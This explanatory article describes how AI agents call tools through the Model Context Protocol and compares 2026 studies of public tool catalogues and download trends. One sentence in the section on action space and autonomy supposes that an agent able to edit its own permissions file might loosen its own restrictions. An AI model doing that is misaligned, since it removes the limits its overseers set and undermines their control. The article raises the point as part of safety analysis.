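# Tool-using AI agents in practice: from reading information to changing code, databases and other systems

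## How a language model uses tools to read and to change things

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take several steps towards a goal. The model on its own takes in text and produces more text. A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call, such as one that reads a file or sends an email. Some tools only fetch information. Others edit code, overwrite a record in a database, move money, publish a web page or change something else. Developers have published many tools of both kinds since late 2024. Tools that change things matter more for safety, because a model's mistake can take effect without going through a person first.

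*How AI agents got good at using tools* (Lee, 2025) explains that ChatGPT had no tools when OpenAI released it in 2022. It could give general travel advice but could not look up a flight, and programmers had to paste their code into the chat window and copy the results back out. Suppose a customer writes to a shop to say that she has moved and that her parcels still go to her old address. A model without tools can draft a courteous reply and write out the steps for an employee to correct the record. It cannot see or change the record, so the old address stays in place until the employee changes it.

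### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the shop's support application gives the model two tools. The first, `get_customer`, takes an email address and returns the matching record. The second, `update_customer_address`, takes a customer number and a new address and overwrites the old one.

The application begins by placing a definition of each tool in the model's context, which is the text that the model works from when it produces its next output. A definition has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, a formal statement of the arguments that the tool accepts. For the second tool it might look like this:

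```json
{
  "name": "update_customer_address",
  "description": "Replace the postal address on a customer's record",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_id": { "type": "string" },
      "address": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["customer_id", "address"]
  }
}
```

With the customer's message and the two definitions in its context, the model doesn't answer yet but writes a structured request, known as a tool call, containing the name `get_customer` and the customer's email address as its argument. The tool call is only text, and the model has no connection to the database. The application reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the context, which now includes the customer's record with the customer number C-1042 and the old address. The model then writes a second tool call, for `update_customer_address`, and copies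 the customer number into it from the first result. The application runs this function too, which changes the database, and returns a confirmation. The model then writes its reply to the customer.

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai (2026) call the software around the model the harness. It controls which tools the model has, what goes into the context, when to retry and when to stop. They treat an agent's performance as a property of the model, harness and environment together, because changing the available commands can change the results even with the same model.

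A schema catches malformed requests but little else. If the model writes C-1024 instead of C-1042, the request is still valid, and another customer's parcels go to the wrong address. Zhu and Cai make the general point that arguments can fit the schema and still be wrong. An agent that reads the wrong record can read again, but one that overwrites the wrong record may destroy the only copy of an address. The risk of repeating a call also depends on the tool. If the connection drops before the confirmation arrives and the application repeats the call, setting the same address twice does no harm, but a refund tool might pay the customer twice.

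### The same loop in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, is an open standard that applications use to offer tools to agents. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools using this standard. The shop can write one server for its customer database, and any application that supports MCP can then use it.

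The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that a person uses, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor. It holds the conversation, works with the model and enforces the rules on consent. The host creates a separate component, called a client, to communicate with each server. The server works on files, a database or an outside service, and it can run on the user's own machine or on the internet.

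In the example, the support application is the host. It might have one client for the customer database and another for email. The full conversation stays with the host, so the database server receives a customer number and a new address but not the customer's complaints about late parcels. The email server cannot access the database server. An overview from the Model Context Protocol project explains that the host combines the tools of all connected servers into one list, so the model works with results from both. Information from one server can therefore reach another through the model's next request.

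Two messages carry the loop. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, set out the usual order. The host fetches the tool definitions with a `tools/list` request and passes them to the model, the model chooses a tool and generates the arguments, the client sends a `tools/call` request, and the result returns to the model for the next step. Without its outer technical fields, the call that changes the address would be:

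```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "update_customer_address",
    "arguments": {
      "customer_id": "C-1042",
      "address": "8 Station Road, Leeds"
    }
  }
}
```

The *Tools* (2026) section of the Model Context Protocol specification describes two ways a call can fail. A protocol error means that the request was faulty, for example because it named a tool that does not exist. An execution error means that the tool received the request but could not carry it out. Clients should pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself. If the database server rejects the address above because it lacks a postcode, the model can look for one in the customer's message and call again. The model could also guess a postcode, and the server would accept a guess in the right format.

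The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own, based on the context and the user's request. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. Both points were already in the first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), and the recommendation is still a "should" rather than a "must". The application determines whether anyone sees an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow a call before it runs.

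### One tool that both reads and writes

The shop's two tools have honest names, and each does one thing. A developer can just as well offer a single tool that accepts any command in SQL, the standard language for querying and altering databases. The specification itself contains an example, `execute_sql`, whose `query` argument is a free string of text. With a tool of this kind the agent can do the whole job in two calls:

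```sql
SELECT address FROM customers WHERE id = 'C-1042';

UPDATE customers SET address = '8 Station Road, Leeds'
WHERE id = 'C-1042';
```

The first command reads from the database and the second writes to it, but both calls use the same tool name, description and schema. If the model leaves out the last line of the second command, it changes every customer's address in the table to Station Road.

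A tool's name therefore does not establish whether it reads or writes, and its description may not either. MCP lets developers attach annotations, optional properties that describe how a tool behaves, but clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This rule is sensible because whoever wrote the tool also wrote the annotations. The command itself and the permissions of the account that runs it are better evidence. If the account has read-only permission, the database will reject the `UPDATE`, however the tool is described.

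### Classes of tool

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, sorts tools into three classes by their direct impact, following a taxonomy from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Perception tools read or fetch data without changing anything. Reasoning tools help the agent plan, calculate or analyse, and Stein also includes memory in this class. Action tools directly change something outside the model, for example by logging in to a website, running code, making a phone call, steering a robotic arm or handing work to another agent.

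A separate distinction concerns reach. A narrow-purpose tool works within one service or operation, while a general-purpose tool opens an unrestricted environment, such as a web browser or a command line. Stein's examples combine the two distinctions:

| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-purpose | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Work through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
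| General-purpose | Search the internet | Audit any website for accessibility | Operate a computer by mouse clicks |

On this scheme, `get_customer` is a narrow-purpose perception tool and `update_customer_address` is a narrow-purpose action tool. The SQL tool, `execute_sql`, is harder to classify because Stein gives each tool one label for direct impact, whatever the agent does with it. Labelling it an action tool means that even harmless lookups count as use of an action tool, but its updates would not be counted as actions if it were labelled a perception tool. It is also unclear whether the tool is narrow-purpose, since it works on only one database but accepts almost any command that database can run.

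Stein used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to assign the labels, and then had people check samples. Fourteen validators, who labelled 100 tools each, agreed with the model on direct impact in 81% of cases. Six experts agreed with it on reach in 72% of cases. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.7 for direct impact and only 0.3 for reach. The figures on reading and acting are therefore based on more reliable labels than the figures on narrow and general tools.

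A tool that changes nothing can still do harm. Zhu and Cai point out that a read operation may expose sensitive material to the model. Every call also sends its arguments to a server, so an agent that pastes a customer's bank details into a web search leaks them, even though web search is a perception tool. For this reason, the MCP specification recommends that applications show users the arguments before sending them.

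### Action space and autonomy

Stein uses the term "action space" for the set of actions that an agent's tools allow it to take. In one of the study's examples, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool together with the login, or a code tool together with an access token. Stein's summary, that tools define the action space, gives too little weight to the credentials in that example, because a browser tool can't open private files without the password. Similarly, MCP lets a server offer each caller only the tools that the caller's permissions cover.

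Stein treats autonomy as a separate property, defined as an agent's ability to fulfil tasks without outside direction or control. It depends on how people configure the system. Voice assistants such as Siri seek the user's input at most steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run through many steps from one prompt, and users can set its default permissions in a file or switch off the permission checks. Stein's third property, goal complexity, is how well an agent breaks down and pursues a large objective over time, which depends on the model and its memory. Zhu and Cai similarly observe that a model can reason well without having any authority to act, and that a weak model can hold broad credentials.

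Two versions of the support agent show why action space and autonomy should be considered separately. One has the SQL tool, but an employee must approve each command. Its action space is large and its autonomy is small, so the shop's safety depends on whether the employee reads the commands. The other has only `get_customer` and `update_customer_address`, and it processes address changes overnight without supervision. It could put thousands of wrong addresses into the database by morning, but it could not delete the order history because neither of its tools can do that.

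A wide action space can lead to greater autonomy if an agent's permissions are stored in an ordinary file that its tools can edit, because the agent might then loosen its own restrictions.

### History: from search to computer use, 2022 to 2025

Language models first used tools mostly to get information. Zhu and Cai trace the loop to research systems such as ReAct, which alternated written reasoning with actions and observations, and Toolformer, which learned when to call an outside function and how to use the result. Chatbots with web search brought tools to the general public. Stein's comparison of usage studies includes data from January to September 2024 on Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot with only perception tools.

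OpenAI tried several ways of connecting ChatGPT to other services. In March 2023, as Lee recounts, it announced plugins for companies such as Expedia and Instacart, which got little use. That autumn it replaced them with GPTs, custom chatbots that could contact an outside service through a feature named "actions". These did not catch on with consumers either. OpenAI also introduced function calling in 2023, according to *mcp deep dive (2026)*, a set of notes on a personal website. This less visible feature, which lasted longer, let developers describe their own functions to a model in a formal schema and get structured requests back. But each model company had its own format, so a connection built for one company's model did not work with another's.

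Agents that change things first became widely used in programming. Lee dates the momentum to June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and coding products such as Cursor began to attract users because of it. According to Zhu and Cai, code suits agents because an agent can work in an isolated copy, tests check part of the result, and version control shows each edit and can often reverse it. A customer database offers much less of this. Research on coding agents also showed how much the tools matter. SWE-agent, a system with commands designed for a language model to search, edit and test code, solved 12.5% of the problems in a benchmark of real software issues. That score is now far out of date, but Zhu and Cai still build on the argument by the system's designers that the interface shapes an agent's behaviour.

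In late 2024 Anthropic released a public beta of computer use, in which the model receives screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI followed with its own Computer-Using Agent. Such an agent can correct the customer's address in an old program that offers no tools by clicking through the same form as an employee. Clicking is less precise than calling `update_customer_address`, which specifies the change, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen at that moment.

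MCP appeared in the same season and dealt with incompatible formats. According to Lee, OpenAI adopted it in March 2025 and Google in April, making a competitor's protocol the industry standard within a few months.

### MCP in 2026

Anthropic donated the MCP standard in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, is the fifth release, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). In their release post for the Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers report close to half a billion downloads a month for the main software kits, the libraries developers use to build clients and servers. This figure does not count tool calls.

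The largest change in July was the removal of sessions. In earlier versions, the client and server began with a handshake and then shared a session. Now each request is independent and carries its own protocol version and capabilities. The `tools/list` and `tools/call` methods remain. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that a server that needs to connect one call with the next returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The support agent already does something similar when it copies C-1042 from the record into the update. The new design makes servers easier to run at scale, but it relies more on the model to copy identifiers accurately.

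When a client calls a server over the web, it must now put the tool's name in a header, a label outside the body of the message, so that a company's gateway can allow or block calls without reading the body. This works well for `update_customer_address`, whose name shows that it writes data. But the name `execute_sql` is the same whether the query looks up a record or empties a table. Developers can also copy chosen arguments into headers, but the specification's own SQL example copies the database's region and leaves the query in the body.

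The server does receive the query, and under the new rules it can respond to a call by requesting more input before it proceeds. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, says in the release post that this will let Supabase's tools check with the user before running a query that would delete data. Whether a server makes such a check depends on its developer. Zhu and Cai stress that the protocol specifies how messages are exchanged but does not guarantee that a tool is safe or has only the access it needs.

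MCP is also only one way for agents to act. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, the programmer Willison (2026) recalls that interest in the protocol surged in 2025, then shifted to skills, which are published instructions for carrying out a workflow with an agent's tools. Developers had noticed that an agent with a terminal and internet access could do most of what MCP did, and more flexibly. Willison has since returned to MCP, partly because he finds its tools easier to audit and control than an open command line. Many agents still have a command line, though, and with the right password such an agent can change the customer's address by typing a command that no MCP server offers, so a catalogue of MCP tools would not list it.

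## What the public tool catalogues contain

Developers publish MCP servers in public tool catalogues, such as directories, registries and sets of repositories (project folders) on GitHub, a website where many programmers share their code. Researchers can use the entries to work out what agents could do if people connected them to these servers. Three teams did this in 2026, and their main figures seem to contradict one another. Stein placed 67% of tools in software and IT. Tang and colleagues, who collected more than seven times as many tools, placed 15% in software development and concluded that MCP has spread beyond it. *Automation’s Early Footprint*, from the research lab of the AI company Cohere, reports that only 2.6% of tools carry out a recorded work task from end to end.

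Most of the contradiction disappears on a closer look at where the teams found their tools and how they sorted them.

### How the three teams counted

Stein searched GitHub for repositories with the phrase "mcp server" in their name, tags, description or README (the document that introduces a project) and at least one star, the site's equivalent of a bookmark. Adding the entries from a registry called Smithery and two popular lists brought the total to 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects without stars, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check that each remaining entry was a real server rather than documentation or unrelated code. Stein also excluded servers that didn't name their tools in their README or description. These steps left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

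In May 2026, Cohere copied the names and descriptions of the tools listed in seven directories. It counted a server only once if several directories listed it, and found 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers.

Tang and colleagues searched source code for tools, starting from 414,733 entries in 17 marketplaces, about a third of them from one Chinese site. They removed dead links, empty projects and bare documentation, and merged entries that led to the same repository, which left 124,267 projects. Of these, 110,482 used one of the seven most common programming languages. The team wrote programs to search this group for the lines where developers register tools, and found 1,328,233 tools, many of them documented only in the source code.

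| | Stein | Cohere | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Sources | GitHub search, Smithery, two lists | Seven directories | 17 marketplaces |
| Where the tools come from | READMEs and descriptions | Directory entries | Source code |
| Servers | 19,388 | 123,069 | 110,482 |
| Tools | 177,436 | 696,291 | 1,328,233 |
| Tools per server | 9 | 6 | 12 |
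| Categories | 12 groups of occupational tasks | Individual occupational tasks | 18 domains adapted from marketplaces |

Tang and colleagues found almost twice as many tools as Cohere in a similar number of servers, probably because directories list fewer tools than the code contains. So the three totals don't show growth over time, even though each later study reported a higher total.

Filters affect the counts just as much. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, searched GitHub for 24 variants of MCP terms and found 148,919 repositories. To exclude toy projects, they kept only active repositories that contained code and had at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits (saved sets of changes). This left 33,319. Requiring all three would have left 3,703.

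For *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub*, Toeppe, Barrak and Ksontini (2026) searched 3,238 repositories that mentioned MCP for code that uses the protocol, and 2,387 passed. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 170 of these by hand. They judged 83% to be genuine and 12% to be false positives, including projects for the Minecraft Coder Pack, which is also abbreviated MCP. The researchers then tightened the rules and removed another 90 repositories. But 12% of 2,387 is about 286, so a good number of false positives probably remain among the final 2,297.

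### Sorting tools by occupation

Stein and Cohere both used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, to classify tools by the kind of work they are for. Version 30.2 contains 18,797 task statements, according to *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), which also uses O\*NET to match the skills of AI agents to occupations. A typical statement is a single sentence, such as "Use computer software to generate new images", one of the tasks of a graphic designer.

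A language model cannot easily pick the best match from a list that long, so Stein adapted a method that Anthropic researchers had devised for sorting conversations with Claude. A program represented the meaning of each task statement as a list of numbers, used these lists to group the statements into 400 clusters, and assigned each cluster to the closest of 12 broad categories, such as healthcare, scientific research or information technology. For each tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the name, the description, the input schema and a summary of the server. The model chose one of the 12 categories, then one of roughly 33 clusters within it, then one of roughly 47 tasks within that cluster, so it considered about 92 options instead of almost 19,000. However, if the model chooses the wrong category, it can no longer select the right task.

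Stein's fourteen validators, who have graduate degrees in machine learning, also checked the top level by choosing categories themselves without seeing the model's choices. Six sorted servers and agreed with the model in 78% of cases, and eight sorted individual tools and agreed in 74%. But the model had put about two thirds of everything into IT, so a validator who always answered "IT" would have agreed with it about two thirds of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which allows for this, was 0.57 for tools and only 0.32 for servers. On the finer levels, two language models agreed with each other in less than 70% of cases, so Stein reports only the top level. The validation gives stronger support to the claim that most of these tools serve IT work than to any exact percentage.

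With that caution, the domains in Stein's collection are as follows:

| Domain | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information technology | 119,685 | 67% |
| Business management, finance and customer service | 31,882 | 18% |
| Scientific research and technical analysis | 8,989 | 5% |
| Art and culture | 6,053 | 3% |
| Education, HR and professional development | 1,857 | 1% |
| All others, including healthcare, logistics and public safety | 8,968 | 5% |

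The business category contains less finance than readers might expect from its name. When Stein sorted the same tools by occupation, 10% fell under sales, 5% under business and financial operations, and about 1% under healthcare practitioners.

The IT category is wide because the model had to give each tool a single best category, and many tools, such as those that edit files or search the web, belong to no particular occupation. Among 12 categories that also include energy, agriculture and transport, IT is the natural place for them. In a second analysis, Stein grouped servers by the similarity of their descriptions, without fixing categories in advance, and the prominent groups within IT included search tools and security tools. The 67% therefore includes a great deal that few people would call software development.

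Stein also used O\*NET to estimate how much is at stake when agents act. The database includes a survey question about how a worker's decisions affect other people and the employer's money and reputation. Most action tools belong to occupations with middling scores on this question, such as systems administration, but finance has more action tools than its score would predict. Outside finance, Stein found a few servers for high-stakes work such as managing medication, filing taxes, navigating drones and drafting legal documents. The tools in high-stakes occupations mostly handle the less critical parts of the job. For example, medical tools process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

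This is a weak measure of danger because the rating applies to the occupation rather than the tool. A systems administrator's job is rated medium-stakes, but that doesn't make a tool that lets an agent delete a company's live database only moderately dangerous.

### The strict test behind the 2.6%

Cohere matched each tool to the closest task statement in O\*NET and then asked a language model whether the tool executes that task. Tools failed if they only inform a person or handle one step of a process that a person still coordinates. Roughly 18,000 of the 696,291 tools passed, or about one in forty.

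The tools that passed match 1,380 different task statements, about 15% of the O\*NET tasks that software could perform. They are spread unevenly across tasks and occupations. Graphic designers have tools for 11 of the 15 tasks that software could do for them, but more than a thousand of those tools match the one statement about generating images. Of the 923 occupations in the analysis, 419 have no tools. Cohere concludes that for a great many jobs "no one is building anything yet", but a survey of public directories cannot establish that.

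Cohere sorted the tools that failed the test into 1,136 categories of work. The largest group, 693 categories, covers recognisable work in smaller pieces than O\*NET records. Another 411 combine several recorded tasks, such as collecting, organising and analysing meeting transcripts. Only about 3% describe work with no counterpart in O\*NET, mostly to do with managing agents, such as choosing a synthetic voice or judging whether an agent can be trusted. There are also many tools that let agents register themselves, find other agents and keep track of sessions. To check the sorting, researchers labelled 120 of the categories without seeing the model's answers, and classed slightly fewer of them as new kinds of work than the model did.

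Cohere's 2.6% measures how often a developer packs an entire recorded task into one tool, not the share of work that agents can do. Developers have little reason to build such tools, since an agent by definition takes several steps. For example, the shop's support agent from the previous section completes a customer's whole request with two tools, because the model coordinates them. `get_customer` only looks up information and `update_customer_address` performs one step, so both would probably fail Cohere's test. A browser or a command line also matches no particular task statement, but it can contribute to hundreds.

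Cohere also calls the 2.6% a floor, arguing that its count can miss tools but cannot overcount them. This holds for the number of matching tools, if the language model judged them correctly, but not for the percentage. Private tools would add to the total as well as to the matches, so including them would raise the percentage only if they matched more often than public ones. Cohere considers this plausible, because companies build many of their private tools for the back-office processes that O\*NET describes, but it has no data on this.

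The occupational comparison is more useful for understanding why developers build the tools they do. Across 178 occupations with enough tools to measure, Cohere compared its counts with well-known estimates of how much language models could speed up each occupation's tasks. The correlation was 0.54, so developers have built more tools for the occupations that researchers expected AI to affect. For 65 occupations, Cohere also had survey data on which tasks workers would like to hand over. These preferences did not predict where the tools are, and expert judgements of what AI can do were a much better predictor. Developers seem to build tools for tasks where AI is feasible, which are usually tasks that people already do in software.

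Cohere then looked at which tasks within an occupation the tools match. In computing and healthcare they tend to match the more specialised tasks, and in legal, production and sales work they match the routine ones. The computing result comes from 30 occupations, but the result for healthcare practitioners comes from only five, a very small sample. Roles such as clinical data manager and biostatistician, with 143 and 82 matched tools, are also far from bedside care.

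### Why 67% and 15% do not show a fall

Neither study gives any reason to think that software's share of agent tools dropped from 67% in March 2026 to 15% in October, although the headlines alone might suggest it.

Tang and colleagues merged the category systems of the 17 marketplaces into 18 domains rather than using occupations. Language models then divided each domain until every branch ended in a group of tools that do the same job. This produced 58,915 groups, which they call capabilities. Software development is one domain. Infrastructure, data, web, security, artificial intelligence and "tooling" are separate domains, though Stein's IT category would include most of what they contain.

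Tang and colleagues give exact shares for only three domains: 15.0% for software development, 11.3% for infrastructure and 11.0% for business. Software development and infrastructure together account for 26.3%. The other domains appear only as bars in a chart, so their exact shares can't be added to this total.

Another part of their study allows a rougher estimate of the share of technical work. To compare the projects behind interchangeable tools, they counted, by domain, the 21,070 capabilities with tools from at least two repositories. Software development, infrastructure, AI, data, security, web and tooling together account for 10,691 of them, or 51%. A domain's share of capabilities can differ from its share of tools. Software development has 13% of these capabilities and 15% of the tools, while business has 6% and 11%. Still, the estimate suggests that technical work makes up roughly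 half of the collection once the categories resemble Stein's.

Several differences between the studies could explain the remaining gap between about half and two thirds. Stein's method assigns tools without a clear occupation to IT. Stein also took servers mostly from GitHub and included only those with a star and a written list of tools, which may favour projects by and for programmers. Tang and colleagues drew heavily on Chinese marketplaces. Their percentages also cover only 953,172 of the 1,328,233 tools, because the rest had no readable description or signature, or did not fit any capability. Running one study's classification on the other's tools would show how much each difference contributes, but nobody has done this.

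Cohere provides the best evidence against a fall in software's share. It collected its tools in May 2026, three months after Stein's data end, and used O\*NET as Stein did. Computing still accounted for most of the tools that matched an occupational task. The matched tools are only 2.6% of Cohere's collection, so the comparison is far from perfect, but it does not point to a collapse.

### One SQL tool in three schemes

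The `execute_sql` tool from the earlier example shows how much depends on the categories. Suppose a developer publishes it with the description "Run an SQL query against a PostgreSQL database".

In Stein's scheme, the model would almost certainly classify the tool under information technology at the first step, and the tool would count towards the 67%. If the server's summary described the database as holding a shop's customers and orders, the model might classify the same code under business management instead. The model also labels tools separately as reading or acting, and this label affects the figures on action tools in downloads. It is hard to predict too, because Stein's prompt lists database queries under perception and running code under action.

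Cohere would look for the closest O\*NET task, perhaps one of a database administrator's, and check whether the tool completes all of it. Running a query is normally one step in such a task, so the tool would probably be among the 97.4% that fail.

Tang and colleagues use this tool as an example, explaining that `execute_sql`, `run_sql` and `execute_query` belong to the same capability if each runs a query that the user provides. They do not name the tool's domain, but data is the obvious choice, which would put it among the 85% of tools that serve domains other than software development.

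So the same few lines of code would support either the claim that agent tools are mostly for IT or the claim that they mostly are not. Chidambaram and colleagues, who grouped repositories by the words in their descriptions, also separate databases (543 repositories) from general MCP tooling (13,393).

The data from Tang and colleagues only partly support the claim that MCP has outgrown software development. Their collection does include many tools for other work, with around 105,000 for business alone, more than half the size of Stein's entire dataset. Their finer sorting also looks fairly accurate. In a random sample of 200 tools, a language model judged that 87% were in the right capability, and most of the errors were between neighbouring capabilities, which would not change a tool's domain. But they have only a single snapshot, and it would take an earlier one, sorted in the same way,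 to show that software development once had a larger share. The claim also depends on not counting database queries, cloud servers and web scrapers as software work. On a definition that most programmers would accept, technical tools are still the largest group by far.

The number of tools in a domain is also a poor guide to their variety. Each implementation of the same operation counts as a separate tool, and Tang and colleagues found 18 that send an email through Gmail. There are 16 tools per capability on average, so a million tools give agents far fewer than a million different things to do. About a quarter of all capabilities have exactly one tool. Software development tools are spread across 8,213 capabilities, and the largest has less than 1% of the domain's tools. Mathematics has only 154 capabilities, and the top five have more than a third of its tools.

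### Growth since January 2025

Stein counted about 4,888 public tools in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026, or 36 times as many. Stein dated each tool by when its server opened. If a server opened in January 2025 with two tools and had 20 when Stein collected its README in October, all 20 count towards January, which makes the growth look smaller than it was. Servers that disappeared before Stein collected the data are missing from the early months, which makes the growth look larger. Abandoned servers that are still online stay in the total. None of these problems could produce a 36-fold rise on its own, but they make the exact multiple unreliable.

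Chidambaram and colleagues counted new repositories each month up to June 2026. Their collection is broader than Stein's because it includes any project that engages with MCP, whether or not it offers tools. The monthly count rose from 1,163 in February 2025 to 2,144 in April, then fell to between 1,190 and 1,800 for the rest of the year. It rose again from 1,918 in January 2026 to a peak of 4,026 in March. Almost half of the repositories date from 2026.

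After March the count fell by about 15% a month. This may well be because newer repositories had less time to qualify for the data, which Chidambaram and colleagues think is the likely explanation. A repository needed three stars, three contributors or 50 commits, and one that opened in May had only a few weeks to reach any of these before the search on 14 June. The same bias lowers the counts for the early months of 2026, though less strongly, so it can't explain the rise to March. Whether the number of new projects has really fallen since then will remain unclear until somebody repeats the search.

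It is much harder to say which fields are growing. Cohere and Tang and colleagues each collected their tools only once, so their data cannot show change over time. Stein charts the cumulative number of tools in each domain, but a cumulative number can only rise, and the shares in the table above cover the whole period. Stein also tracked payment tools separately and found rapid growth.

Only Chidambaram and colleagues compare shares over time, splitting their repositories at 1 January 2026. General MCP tooling made up 47.2% of repositories before that date and 47.4% after. The combined share of media, email, finance, databases and biomedicine fell from 14.8% to 12.8%. The later group covers less than six months and is about as large as the earlier one, so these topics still gained more new repositories per month than before, though they grew more slowly than the rest.

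Nine smaller topics, including browsers, cryptocurrency payments, mobile apps, travel and law, together rose from 8.2% to 12.3%. About half of that increase comes from one topic, compliance with the European Union's AI Act, which grew from 3 repositories to 307. The words most typical of this topic include "meok" and "labs", which suggests that a single publisher produced many of its repositories. If so, that publisher accounts for a good part of the clearest shift between fields in the data. More than a quarter of all the repositories also fit no topic. There is therefore no good evidence here on whether agent tools are spreading steadily from programming into other occupations.

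### Servers written with AI help

Developers increasingly use AI agents to write the servers that give agents their tools. Stein looked for signs of this in each project's history on GitHub. Some coding agents add a line to each commit that names them as co-author. Others leave a configuration file, such as `CLAUDE.md`, or work under their own account. Stein also searched for the names of AI coding tools in commit messages and in pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change. Stein counted a project if at least one sign dated from its first month, to exclude projects whose developers began using an agent later.

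By this measure, developers had AI help with 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Over the whole period, servers built with AI help make up 28% of all servers and offer 36% of all tools, so they have more tools on average. Claude accounts for 69% of these servers, Cursor and GitHub Copilot for 9% each, and OpenAI's products for 6%.

Stein regards these numbers as an underestimate, because code that a developer copies from a chat window leaves no trace in the project's history, and some ways of merging changes erase the co-author lines. This is plausible, but another kind of error could inflate the numbers. MCP servers are often made for use with Claude Code, so a developer may well mention it in a commit message because it will call the tools, not because it wrote them. Stein acknowledges that such mentions carry the highest risk of false positives. In a sample of 197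 repositories that Stein examined more closely, 55 showed signs of AI help, and mentions were among the signs in 37.

Stein used that sample to compare the method with Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classified 85 of the 197 READMEs as largely AI-written. Stein's method had found signs of AI help in 24 of those 85 projects and 31 of the other 112, which is 28% of each group. Stein points out that the two methods measure different things, since a person can write the code and leave the README to a chatbot, or the reverse. That is a fair explanation, but it also means that the comparison doesn't confirm the method and can't show how large an underestimate there might be.

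The direction of the trend is probably still right, because stray mentions could not easily explain a tenfold rise. But part of the rise may reflect a change in how programmers use AI. A programmer who switched from pasting code from ChatGPT to using Claude Code would move from "no AI" to "AI" in these data, despite using AI throughout.

Now that an agent can write a server in an afternoon, a developer may publish 20 to see whether anyone wants them. This weakens Cohere's assumption that every published tool shows a developer judged a piece of work ready for a machine, which was reasonable when a server took days to write. Coding agents may also weaken the filters that researchers use to remove toy projects, since an agent can easily produce 50 commits. Most new servers in Stein's data already showed signs of AI help by the time repositories surged in 2026, so some of the surge may reflect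 easier production more than greater demand.

### Private and unused tools

Companies build MCP servers for their own order systems, payrolls and customer databases and have no reason to publish them, so all three teams miss these servers. Tang and colleagues also leave out any server without public source code, including those a company hosts itself and offers over the internet. The gap matters most for safety, because a bank's internal tool for changing account limits is more consequential than most of what is on GitHub. Because private tools are missing, the small number of public tools in law or medicine isn't evidence that agents do little in those fields.

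Catalogues miss short-lived tools, such as a program that an agent with a command line writes for one task, runs and then discards. Stein warns that counting published tools will stop being useful if agents start building their own as they need them. Even when a general-purpose tool is in a catalogue, its entry doesn't show what agents use it for. An agent could use a browser tool to read the news or to file tax returns.

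The catalogues also contain many tools that perhaps nobody uses, since a developer can list a server that no one else ever connects to an agent. GitHub records few signs of interest. In the data of Chidambaram and colleagues, three quarters of the active repositories with code had fewer than three stars, fewer than three contributors and fewer than 50 commits. Tang and colleagues found a median of two stars for repositories that offer a unique capability and one star for those that do not. Stars are a poor measure of use, because people star projects they never run and use others without starring them. But use matters, because a tool that deletes files poses no danger while it is only listed in a catalogue, and a single popular browser tool may carry out more actions than a hundred thousand others combined.

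## What download counts show about reading and acting

Since a published tool may have no users, Stein also counted monthly downloads of the servers. The share of downloads accounted for by action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, such as GitHub, Google, PayPal and Stripe, it rose from 21% to 71%.

The published tools divide quite differently:

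| | Share of published tools | Share of downloads, whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Perception tools | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning tools | 13% | 3% |
| Action tools | 36% | 65% |
| General-purpose tools of any class | 14% | 45% |

Developers have published more tools for reading than for acting, but the most downloaded servers offer mainly action tools. Company servers received 45 million of the 78 million downloads in the data, so their figures count many of the same downloads and don't independently confirm this pattern.

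The rise in the action share also seems to have come early. Monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so the later months dominate any total. The action share for the whole period, 64.8%, is almost the same as the share in the final month, so the share must already have been around 65% in the months that produced most of the downloads. Stein's fitted trend line also levels off. Extending a straight line from 27% through 65% to predict 90% a year later would therefore be a mistake.

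The starting figure is the less reliable of the two. MCP came out on 25 November 2024, so its first month covered only six days, and a few popular servers could have changed the share a lot. In a blog post for the AI Security Institute, Stein gives a starting share of 24% instead of 27% and doesn't explain the difference. The rise is large with either number, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Browser and computer control

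In the first months, most downloads went to tools for reading and reasoning. The first action tools to spread connected an agent to a particular piece of software, and tools for running code added a little. Later growth came mostly from what Stein calls computer use, which covers browser automation and control of a computer by mouse. The examples among company servers are Microsoft's Playwright server, which lets an agent operate a web browser, and tools for controlling a mobile phone or a Mac desktop.

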